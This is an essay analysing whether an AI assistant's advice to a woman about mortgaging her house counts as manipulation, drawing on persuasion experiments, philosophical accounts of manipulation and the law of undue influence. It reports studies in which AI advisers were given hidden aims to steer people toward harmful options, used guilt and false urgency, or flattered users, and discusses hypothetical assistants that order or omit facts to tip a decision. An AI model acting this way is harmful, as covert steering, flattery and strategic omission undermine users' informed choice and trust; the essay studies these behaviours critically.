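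So the measured advantage comes mostly from how much the model can say, and there is little sign that it understands people better than a good debater does. Of the three parts of the capability gap, these experiments show a large lead in having facts available. They provide much less evidence about predicting the individual or planning a conversation many exchanges ahead.

The AI still failed to persuade about half of the people who began by opposing the position. After talking to it, 48% of them supported the position, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Most of the effect also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections months away, but less so about a mortgage, because the woman could sign it the next morning.

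Someone who hears a good argument ought to change their view, so moving towards the adviser's view is not in itself a failure to resist. These experiments measure how far people moved, but not whether they had good reason to move.

### Getting people to act

The mortgage is an action, and a change of opinion may not predict action well. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people in which an AI model tried to get them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

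The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies of the second. With so few strategies, the second figure is compatible with a fairly strong link, but the ranking of strategies also suggests that the two effects differ. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst way to get signatures. It raised the signature rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model mix every technique. The researchers also found that the model changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and changed behaviour mainly among people who already had.

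That pattern fits the woman rather well. She may have wanted to help her son before she typed the question, and needed only encouragement. A judge who asks whether the assistant changed her mind could conclude that it didn't, and miss the influence it had.

In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person on average, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. However, the stakes were far smaller than in a decision about a house, and an experiment with stakes that large would be unethical.

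### Advisers with hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the mortgage case by testing advice on personal decisions. In the study, 233 people considered imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser, and rated them again. One adviser tried to help, another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

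In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when the adviser had only a hidden aim, 59.6% when it also had tactics, and 28.3% when it was helpful. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 62.3% for the adviser with only a hidden aim and 35.8% for the helpful one, which makes the difference about 27 points instead of 33.

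The tactics therefore added almost nothing to the number of bad decisions, but they made the adviser's ulterior motive easier to notice. Among people who had discussed money, 28.9% of those with the tactical adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only a hidden aim. Most people still called both advisers helpful.

These effects are large, and they concern the kind of decision the woman faced. But the researchers built the advisers to do harm, and some of what the advisers promoted did not exist. The experiment shows that people often fail to resist a dishonest adviser when they have nothing at stake and no reason to be suspicious, but not that honest advice from an equally able system would sway them in the same way. The helpful adviser provides some evidence about honest advice, since people switched to the best option in 31.7%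 of its financial cases. But they switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of those cases, so a bad decision after a conversation is weak evidence that the adviser was trying to cause it.

At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine larger studies of this kind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. In another, they gave it the same goal without telling it to use those tactics, and instructed it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards. In the financial task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their choice.

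Both versions of the model were better than the cards at changing people's minds about the funds and getting them to stake the bonus. With health supplements, the model did much worse. The version that wasn't told to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief people already leaned towards. The health cards may have been more convincing because they were written as reviews from other users. Still, a finding about one kind of advice evidently doesn't carry over to another.

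The DeepMind team also used another AI model to count manipulative tactics in the conversations about public policy. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model being studied was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. The extra tactics often made no difference to the outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when a conversation was already going badly. Still, they mean a judge can't measure how far the assistant influenced the woman by counting suspicious sentences in the transcript.

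### Telling good advice from bad

Someone can follow advice because she finds the reasons convincing or because the adviser said so. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate the two using everyday moral problems. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online.

Their first study gave 189 people AI-written advice, attributing the same text to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. Advice to be selfish produced answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than advice to be generous. The stated source made no detectable difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable. In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot questions of their own. Half of them got absurd answers, such as dealing with lazy colleagues through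 daily interpretive dance, and rated the chatbot very poorly. When it then gave sensible-sounding advice on a moral problem, they followed it as much as the other half did.

The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons the chatbot gave for recommending the selfish option. It gave good reasons, a neutral restatement of the problem, or nonsense about laptops becoming sentient and squirrels that tell fortunes. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. A bare recommendation moved people about seven points toward that option, while nonsense moved them about seven points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer if nothing looks wrong.

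That reading is reasonable, but another is possible. Anyone told to sell the laptop for more money can work out the reason on their own, so people may have learned nothing new from the "good reasons". But people often lack the facts on political questions, and there the number of facts made a great difference. The woman's decision resembles both cases. She needs no help to see why a parent would want to help a son, but she may not know how lenders treat a borrower who falls behind.

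Where people do need facts, they are bad at spotting false ones. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is the best evidence for the claim that people cannot evaluate what an AI adviser tells them, at least during the conversation. The same would be true of a human adviser, but the AI gives the listener several times as many claims to check, even compared with the coached debaters.

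Noticing that an adviser has tailored its advice doesn't seem to help people resist it much. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people ranked options, read a personalised AI argument, and ranked the options again. They noticed the personalisation but still moved towards the AI's ranking, with no clear rise in how correct or trustworthy they thought it was. Those who disagreed most with the AI at the start thought its advice less correct but moved furthest, partly because they had further to move. People who rated themselves as more expert moved less.

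Flattery may be harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, found that AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human respondents did. In experiments where people discussed real conflicts in their lives, flattering models left them more convinced that they were right and more willing to use the model again. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* describes research in which participants found flattering and balanced answers equally neutral. When one user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years to a girlfriend, a model replied that this seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship. A mother who hopes to hear that her son's business will do well is vulnerable to this kind of answer.

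### Vigilance and skill

Vigilance is psychologists' term for the ability to decide which advice to use and which to discard. An experiment on AI models suggests that being good at a task and being good at rejecting bad advice about it can be separate abilities. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best offer among listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, which knew the right answers, advised them.

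Without advice, the models' average success rates were between 67% and 74%. Helpful advice raised their success to 91%, and malicious advice cut it by about 41 percentage points. A model's success alone didn't reliably predict its success under malicious advice. The models didn't resist the malicious advice even though they could evaluate it. When the researchers asked them to rate the advice on a scale from −1 to 1, they gave the malicious advice −0.47 on average and the helpful advice 0.54.

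Under the team's remedy, a vigilant model first works out its own answer without seeing the advice, and separately rates what the adviser recommends. Each rating raises or lowers a running trust score for the adviser, between 0 and 1. When the two answers differ, the model follows the adviser only if that score is higher than its estimate of its own success rate. This restored 36 of the points lost to malicious advice but lost 17 points when the advice was good. The loss makes sense because an honest adviser has to build up trust before the model will follow it. If a model succeeds 70% of the time alone and starts with trust of 0.5, the adviser has to make about four suggestions rated 0.5 before the model will follow the adviser over its own answer.

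By the same rule, someone who knows little about a subject should follow an adviser she trusts only moderately. If the woman would get a question about mortgages right three times in ten by herself, she is sensible to defer to an adviser she half trusts. Her deference is therefore poor evidence that anything has gone wrong. The study tested AI models on only 24 tasks, so its results are not direct evidence about people.

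An adviser can also be persuasive without being skilled, so an assistant that easily persuades the woman has not shown that it understands lending. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) reports how language models did at Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly working against the group. The more persuasive models won between 40% and 51% of their games, compared with between 54% and 57% for the more compliant ones.

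### Allowing for a known slant

Suppose the woman knows that her assistant likes to please her. She could try to discount what it says. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, use a simple model to work out how well this would go. Two people start with different estimates of the same quantity, and the AI shades its advice to each in the direction that person already leans. If w is the weight they give to advice, D the distance between their starting estimates, β the amount of shading and b the amount they expect, then advice changes the distance between them by

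w[2(β − b) − D].

For example, two parents might disagree by £2,000 a month about what the same business will earn, and each give the AI's figure a weight of one half. The AI shifts the figure it gives each parent by £600 towards that parent's own view. If both parents expect exactly this shift, they subtract it, and their disagreement shrinks by £1,000. If neither expects any shift, it shrinks by only £400. If the shift is £1,200 and neither expects it, their disagreement grows by £200.

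In these experiments, the information in AI advice generally outweighed the flattery, so the advice brought people's choices closer together. More flattery weakened this effect. Participants did not prefer the more flattering advice, which seems at odds with Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattery made people want to come back. But the tasks were different, and people may well want more comfort about a quarrel than about a matter of fact.

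In this simple model, a user who expects the right amount of slant loses nothing on average. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Egorov and Sonin (2026), models an AI that knows more than the user and cares about both being accurate and how well off the user feels. The AI therefore tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe and makes its messages depend less on the facts. A user who understands the AI's motives can filter out the predictable tilt, but she still learns less because she cannot recover information the messages leave out.

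Suppose the son's business is equally likely to have a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of surviving. An assistant that adds ten percentage points to every figure does no harm to a user who knows it does this, since she can subtract them. Another assistant says "risky" if the chance is 20% and "promising" otherwise. A user who knows this and hears "promising" can correctly infer an average chance of 60%. But she can't tell whether the chance is 40% or 80%, and she might mortgage the house at 80% but not at 40%.

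So "she cannot correct for it" can be only partly true, because she may be able to undo the slant without recovering the information it hid. Egorov and Sonin find that more sophisticated users interpret messages better but can lead the AI to send less informative ones, while better-informed users receive more informative and less slanted advice. These results concern an idealised adviser, and a real assistant may not have the motives assumed in the model.

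According to the model, an investigator who can't change the facts can still work out how far the AI's answers respond to them, by separately varying what a user says she hopes for and what she says she believes. This refines the earlier idea of asking the assistant the mortgage question as two different parents. One parent would hope the business is sound but doubt it, another would hope so and believe it, and others would cover the remaining combinations.

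### Longer relationships and stronger advisers

None of these experiments had an adviser much like the woman's. Most of the conversations were between strangers, lasted less than a quarter of an hour, and had little or nothing at stake. Paid participants read what the model writes, which people at home may not do, so the results could overstate its influence. The results could also understate it, because messages from someone the reader already knows can be unusually effective, and reliance may grow with use. The advisers also weren't vastly superior to people. Human debaters could match one system once it had to write at their pace, so testing it doesn't show what would happen with a system that understood its listener far better than the debaters did.

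Forecasts have to go beyond this evidence. Growth in model size alone gives little cause for alarm. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, it would take more than seven tenfold increases to add 12 points, roughly the effect the better models already had. But other factors mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Combining the best model, training and instructions gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The later contest with human experts used models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and developers had already released more capable ones by the autumn of 2026.

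The same researchers list reasons for doubt: more computing power may become too expensive, psychology may limit how far anyone can be persuaded, and few people will choose to sit through long, fact-filled political arguments. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* similarly predicts that most people will go on following little political news, and that it will be hard to use AI to change public opinion durably on a large scale. The doubts about attention are sound for politics, but they give the woman little protection, because she asked the question herself, cares a great deal about the answer, and will read all of it.

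In the most serious forecast, a very capable system would need no special talent for persuasion, because people who kept overruling it would keep doing worse than people who didn't. If an adviser has been right about a woman's tax return, her knee and her boiler, she has good reason to believe it about her mortgage. If it also summarises her post and finds her articles, it influences the information she can weigh against its advice. Sceptics reply that governments have long relied on technical advisers who know far more than they do and have biases of their own, and have managed tolerably well. They add that deferring to an adviser because it is usually right is different from being persuaded by it. That distinction seems correct, but the comparison with technical advisers holds only while the person taking the advice can still follow the arguments, or find another expert who can.

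## Testing the advice itself

AI advisers are hard to resist in some experiments and easy to ignore in others, so a judge can't decide the mortgage case from the size of the capability gap. The judge can instead ask whether the assistant's single answer to the woman was manipulative. Philosophers have proposed several tests for manipulation, which sometimes give different results.

Suppose an assistant advises a woman on whether to mortgage her house to secure her son's business loan. It tells her about his order book, then explains that the lender could sell her house if he stopped paying, and recommends the mortgage. Everything it says is accurate, and she understands it. The transcript doesn't show why the order book came first. The assistant may usually explain the business before the security because people find loans easier to follow that way. Or it may have steered her by putting the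 order book first because it predicted that she would then sign.

The assistant's reason for choosing an order matters even though it had to choose one. Some people argue that an unavoidable influence can't be manipulation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a packed underground train on his way to a job interview. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him when he uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

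### Getting around a person's reason

Many philosophers have held that manipulation bypasses a person's reason or interferes with it. Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, would be a clear example, because a message flashes past too quickly to notice and the viewer buys a drink without having considered whether to. Few everyday complaints about manipulation are like this. A father who tells his daughter that he is used to eating alone can manipulate her only if she thinks about what he has said.

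Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, considers several weaker versions of the idea and rejects them all. One is that the manipulator disrupts the other person's reasoning without bypassing it. For example, a man who doesn't want to see a play might set off his companion's compulsion to check the stove, so that she turns back halfway to the theatre. But a manipulator can also exploit an existing flaw in someone's reasoning without disrupting it. Gorin imagines a 90-year-old patient who insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks is futile. The doctor knows she would still want it if he said that 90% of patients survive it, so he tells her, truthfully, that 10% don't, and she declines.

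To cover the doctor's case, one could say that a manipulator prevents a person's reasoning from serving her own aims. The patient wanted every treatment that might help, and the doctor's wording led her to refuse one. In Gorin's counterexample, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques is convinced that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. James finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James exploited no bias, and Jacques acted consistently with everything he believed and valued.

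Widening the account to cover every influence that isn't strictly rational creates the opposite problem, because too much then counts as manipulation. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects would count, and so would dressing up for an interview, since it tells the panel very little about what the candidate is like on other days.

On this account, the assistant that uses a usual order doesn't manipulate the woman, because it gave her reasons and she weighed them. The steering assistant does, on the version that covers the doctor, provided that the order alone tipped her decision, since which fact she hears first has no bearing on whether the loan serves her aims. The capability gap doesn't amount to manipulation on any version. The assistant's forecast comes true through her reasoning, which still works even when it can be predicted. However, a better predictor will find more weak points in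 her reasoning.

### Trickery

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the influencer sees as the norms for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello, giving him false beliefs, groundless suspicions and unjustified jealousy.

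One advantage of the account is that it covers more than false beliefs. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) discusses an American television advertisement from 1964 that showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and hinted that one candidate might start a war. People often cite it as a textbook case of manipulation, but it is hard to find the deception in an appeal to fear. On Noggle's earlier account, the advertisement is still manipulative if its makers thought the fear was excessive. Similarly, an assistant could manipulate the woman without saying anything false, by making her dwell on her son's disappointment for longer than the assistant thought it deserved.

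Because the norms are the influencer's own, an honest mistake isn't manipulation. If the assistant believes in the son's business and is wrong, it has given bad advice without manipulating anyone. Other philosophers would ask whether the belief or emotion is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it.

The philosopher Claudia Mills described a manipulator as someone who passes off bad reasons as good ones, and who judges reasons by how well they work. Gorin objects that manipulators sometimes use reasons they know to be good, because a good reason may work better than a bad one. In one of Gorin's cases, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months, and spends that time giving her sensible advice and sound arguments to win her trust. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If she later read his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating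 her all along.

A defender of Noggle can reply that the man was trying to make her trust somebody who was about to lie to her, which by his own standards was a faulty state of mind. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives a harder case, in which a politician who doesn't care about the environment notices that voters do, and wins office by giving good arguments for protecting it. She may well think that the arguments are sound and that the voters are right to accept them. If she manipulated them, she did it without trying to put them in a faulty state of mind.

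On Noggle's account, the steering assistant manipulated the woman if it was trying to make her give the order book more weight than it thought right. But if it judged that her fear of losing the house was exaggerated, and started with the order book to correct that fear, then it was trying to bring her thinking closer to the ideal and did not manipulate her.

The capability gap is a bigger problem for this account than for the previous one. An adviser that understands lending far better than she does will always leave her with a cruder picture than its own. If that were enough, every simplification would be trickery. But the account counts advice as trickery only if the adviser tries to leave her short of its own standards. This adviser simplifies because she couldn't use the full picture, and she ends up less mistaken than she began.

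### Pressure

Nagging and sulking are hard to describe as trickery. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening for a month isn't hiding anything. Some philosophers therefore place manipulation on a scale between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that nobody could reasonably resist. The doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug belongs somewhere in the middle.

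Pressure can't be the complete definition of manipulation, because Iago manipulates Othello by deceiving him, without putting any pressure on him. Most supporters of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Joel Rudinow adds that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a weakness they think will make the target unable to resist. Noggle has more recently tried to unite pressure with trickery by arguing that both work through mistakes. Someone who gives in to nagging acts against her better judgment, while someone who falls for a trick has a faulty belief or emotion.

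The assistant's answer attached no unpleasant consequence to saying no, so on this account it didn't manipulate the woman, whatever its reason for the order. It would have if it had kept returning to the subject after she declined, or told her that it had expected better of her. An adviser that knows a person in detail can tell which consequences she can't bear, which makes its pressure more effective, but the knowledge isn't itself pressure. She may feel awkward contradicting something so much better informed, and that pressure does come with the gap. A judge would learn little about it from one answer, though, because it depends on how she has come to regard the assistant.

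People can also apply pressure by changing someone's situation. In one of Rudinow's cases, a psychiatric clinic turns a man away, telling him that he doesn't belong there. He then climbs a water tower, and the police who talk him down bring him back and ask the clinic to admit him, which it does. An assistant that can act for its user could do something similar by filling in the loan application and booking the valuer before she has decided.

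### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly influences another person's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. People can take an influence they know about into account and include it when they explain their choices, but they feel like puppets when they later discover a hidden one.

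Their examples come mostly from online advertising. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook could tell from teenagers' activity when they felt anxious, stupid or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. Such targeting would fit the definition well, because the teenager would see the advertisement but not the reason for its timing.

Guilt trips and peer pressure are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, since their targets usually notice them. Susser and colleagues suspect that these are failed attempts at hidden influence. That may be true of a subtle guilt trip, but the teenager who wants a phone isn't trying to hide anything. Klenk also argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt. People also probably can't allow for every influence they notice. In the experiment where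 an AI gave people personalised arguments about how to rank options, they noticed the personalisation but still moved towards the AI's ranking.

The gap comes closer to being manipulation by itself on this account than on any other. If the woman can't follow the assistant's planning, its influence is hidden from her even when it is concealing nothing. That would support verdict (a), that all its advice is manipulative, if manipulation were simply hidden influence, but the full definition also requires an intention and the exploitation of a weakness. Most patients couldn't work out why a surgeon mentions the anaesthetic before the scar, but the surgeon isn't exploiting anything by doing so.

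The steering assistant meets the full definition if it intended the order to influence her through a bias she didn't know she had. The assistant that followed its usual order doesn't meet it, and could tell her why the business came first if she asked. The steering assistant's conduct would still be manipulation if the outcome were good. Susser and colleagues regard placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria as plausibly manipulative, though possibly justified. They don't object to nutrition labels, which help people think about what they are eating.

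### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's account, manipulators choose a method of influence because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Klenk thinks this indifference is what matters, and that philosophers have been mistaken to search for something bad that manipulators are trying to do. A method reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to do what they have reason to do, and to do it because they recognise the reason. Pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons, as arguments can.

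An influence counts as non-manipulative only if the influencer would have chosen another method had this one not revealed reasons, and the method does reveal reasons to the particular person being influenced.

The account explains cases that trouble its rivals. The nagging teenager, the politician with the good environmental arguments and the cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level all picked whatever would work. Klenk compares them to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Klenk later replaced the term "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators are clever schemers. Influencers don't have to care about the other person's welfare to avoid being manipulative. A marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits needn't worry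 about the goals of everyone who passes it.

But much harmless behaviour fails the test. Candidates wear a suit to an interview because suits work, and parents often just want a small child to put her shoes on. Klenk accepts that lovers and parents manipulate, and holds that whether this is wrong depends on the context. So a judge who adopts the account can't conclude that behaviour is wrong just because it is manipulative.

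The persuasion system wrote at least twelve candidate replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would shift the listener furthest. This is close to a pure case of indifference, because the system scored replies on the size of the shift and not on whether the listener had seen a reason. The steering assistant is indifferent in the same way, and so is an assistant rewarded in training for being thanked, if it starts with the order book because hopeful parents are grateful for that. The second assistant isn't trying to sell a mortgage or mislead anyone, so an account of manipulation that requires such an aim would not cover it.

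For the most part, the gap only gives an indifferent adviser more methods to choose from. But if an adviser understood a subject so much better than its listener that nothing it said could make her recognise the real reasons, then under the second condition any advice she followed might count as manipulation, however much the adviser cared. Mortgages can be explained, so mortgage advice doesn't raise this problem. Where the reasons can't be explained, whether the advice is manipulation depends on whether the adviser's good record is itself a reason to follow it, and usually it is. A customer who takes the right cold remedy because a competent pharmacist recommended it has acted on a reason, though he couldn't explain the chemistry.

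### True arguments with something left out

An adviser can also be sincere, care about reasons, and still leave one out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that he would count against her view. She thinks they would mislead him, so she avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions:

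1. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of some true information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately keeps quiet about this information for fear that it will mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the silence.

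The second condition distinguishes Anna, who wants Bob to believe the truth, from the adviser who showed a gambler genuine results from only one of two slot machines to make her switch to the worse one. In the mortgage case, suppose the assistant thinks the loan is a mistake. It knows that one of the son's competitors has just closed, and judges that whatever ruined the competitor threatens the son too. But it predicts that the woman will take the news to mean more customers for him, so it doesn't tell her.

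This may well save her house. Breakey argues that it still wrongs her, because she didn't agree to it, it treats her as unable to weigh the evidence, and it takes over a decision that was hers to make. It also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", since it works only while she doesn't know about it. When her son mentions the competitor, she may abandon her new belief and stop trusting the assistant even where it was right. Her freedom to look for more information elsewhere is a weak defence, because she had no reason to think anything was missing. Breakey allows that keeping quiet might be justified in rare emergencies.

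No adviser can mention everything, and Breakey doesn't count it as rational manipulation to put the strongest points first, run out of time, or leave out what the listener already knows. Arguing one side isn't manipulation either in a role where everyone expects it, as with a salesman. Hiding a fact in the small print does count, if the purpose is to suppress it. Mixed roles are the hard cases. A doctor recommends a treatment but also owes the patient the information needed for informed consent. A car salesman may owe a friend a frank answer that a stranger wouldn't get. The assistant is in much the same position as the doctor when it both recommends and informs.

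An adviser has wide latitude in choosing which facts to present. If twenty facts bear on the mortgage and the woman will read only five, the adviser can choose from 15,504 sets of five, all of them true. Lack of space is a fair excuse for leaving facts out on one evening, but a weaker one over several years of conversation.

An adviser that barely knows her rarely meets the third condition, because it can't tell which facts would mislead her, while one that predicts her well will meet it all the time. The gap doesn't make that adviser a manipulator, since it still has to decide to keep quiet. But the more it knows about what she would find relevant, the less easily it can call an omission innocent.

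### Whether a machine needs intentions

Most of these accounts describe somebody who intends, tries or cares, and it is disputed whether an AI system does any of these. Philosophers have already loosened the requirement for people. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that someone wants to get their way and is reckless about how, even if they aren't aware of it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. This makes them feel guilty, and she seems to be manipulating them, though she doesn't consciously mean to. But Joan presumably has motives even if she doesn't recognise them, whereas an AI system may have none.

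We can't always solve this problem by saying that the real manipulators are the people who built the system. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a summary of the philosophy paper "Manipulative Machines", describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that will interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up pairing videos calling for insurrection with gun advertisements, because both sympathisers and frightened opponents keep watching and clicking. It seems to manipulate at least the frightened opponents, but the engineer had no idea that this would happen.

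Simply dropping intentions from the definition of manipulation makes it too broad. Daniel, three months sober, is having dinner with friends when he sees someone who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger's face has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

One response is to keep the present concept and fit machines under it as well as possible. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that they exert something like manipulation. Others would call the algorithm manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent such effects. The Cardiff summary instead recommends revising the concept, so that a feature or behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and exists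 partly because of that tendency. This covers the algorithm, which shows the videos partly because they keep people watching more than they would have rationally chosen to, but not the stranger's face, whose effect on Daniel doesn't explain why it looks as it does. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* takes a similar approach, requiring that the influence be non-accidental rather than intentional.

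The revised concept may still be too broad. A baby's cry is presumably so piercing in part because piercing cries make adults respond before they have thought about it, so every baby would count as a manipulator. Some evolutionary psychologists already use "manipulation" about as broadly as "influence" and would accept this result. But if the concept covers babies, a finding of manipulation no longer implies that anyone is at fault. Cardiff University's answer is to call the algorithm the manipulator and make the company responsible for taking precautions before releasing it.

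The revised concept helps a judge because evidence can settle whether it applies. An investigator can find out whether the order book comes first because training rewarded answers that pleased hopeful parents, or because people understood the loan better that way. By contrast, nobody can look inside the assistant for an intention and be sure of recognising one.

### Questions about a single answer

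Judges don't have to choose one definition. Anne Barnhill, who has written widely on manipulation, suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to find the specific feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. The accounts above, taken together, suggest these questions about the assistant's answer:

1. Did it say anything false, or leave her with a false belief that it could have foreseen and corrected?
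2. Did it leave out a true fact that it had reason to think she would want? If so, was lack of room the real reason?
3. Why did it choose this order, emphasis and wording? Would it have chosen differently if it had expected them to have the opposite effect on her decision?
4. Did its words help her to see reasons, and would it have used them if they hadn't?
5. Did it arouse more fear, guilt or hope than the facts justified, or make her dwell on something minor?
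6. Did it make refusing costly, by nagging or shaming her or by taking steps that were hard to undo?
7. Did it pick its moment or its appeal to suit a weakness that it knew about, such as tiredness or loneliness?
8. Could it have told her beforehand why it was answering in this way, without spoiling the effect?

The transcript will help with some of these, but it can't show what the assistant would have said in other circumstances. An investigator can test that by running the same version of the assistant again with one detail changed, whereas a human adviser can only say what he would have done. For example, the investigator could keep all the facts about the loan but change the woman's history so that hearing about the house first would make her sign. If the assistant now starts with the house, it was probably choosing the order for its effect on her decision.

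One bad answer doesn't necessarily make the advice manipulative. Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of conditions defines manipulation, and that influences resemble the clear cases to varying degrees. The features that count include getting into the target's head, exploiting vulnerabilities and not being transparent. A large capability gap almost automatically produces some of these features. On Cohen's view, it could therefore make everything the assistant says more like manipulation without making it a clear case.

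Suppose the assistant does well on every question. It starts with the house and explains why. It tells her about the competitor, corrects her optimism about both the business and the cost of moving, and recommends a loan half the size. The investigator changes her history and gets the same answer in the same order. She can say in her own words what will happen if her son stops paying, and the next morning she signs for the smaller loan. When her sister asks why, she gives the right reasons. She adds that she would have sold the house if the assistant had recommended that instead, because it would have had good reasons for that too, and she hasn't gone against it in three years. The answer isn't manipulative under any of the five accounts, yet her sister could reasonably doubt that the decision was her own.

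## Testing the relationship: the law of undue influence

English judges have dealt with doubts like the sister's for more than two centuries under equity, a body of rules that developed alongside the common law to stop people from using their legal rights unfairly. In an 1807 case about a gift, Lord Eldon asked what had produced the giver's intention to give and whether her advisers had protected her as they should, rather than whether she knew what she was doing.

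The common law gave relief only for duress, which at first meant little more than violence. Courts of equity dealt with subtler kinds of influence. Lord Nicholls gave the leading speech in the House of Lords in the *Etridge* appeals of 2001. He thought people gain influence over one another in too many ways for anyone to define undue influence more exactly than by asking whether the consent was free.

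### Proven acts and presumed abuse

Someone who alleges actual undue influence has to prove that the other party did something improper, such as making threats or bullying her. According to Radcliffe Chambers' *Undue Influence and Duress* (2019), a person making a gift "may be led but she must not be driven". The test is whether, if free and informed, she could have said that she didn't want to do it but had to. The woman would not say that about her mortgage, but she might if the assistant had raised the loan every evening until she gave in. Secret steering could conceivably count too, though she would have to prove it, because Lord Justice Lindley's Victorian description of these cases, quoted in Sheehan's *Defendant-Sided Unjust Factors* (2016), includes cheating as well as coercion.

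To establish presumed undue influence, a claimant normally shows that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for explanation because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it. The court will then infer, without proof of any particular act, that the other party abused her trust, unless he produces evidence that he didn't. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), an impoverished father had persuaded his children to use property they were due to inherit as security for his mortgage debts. The children won, although nobody could prove that he had pressured them, because they were still under his control and knew little about business, and he never came to court to explain himself.

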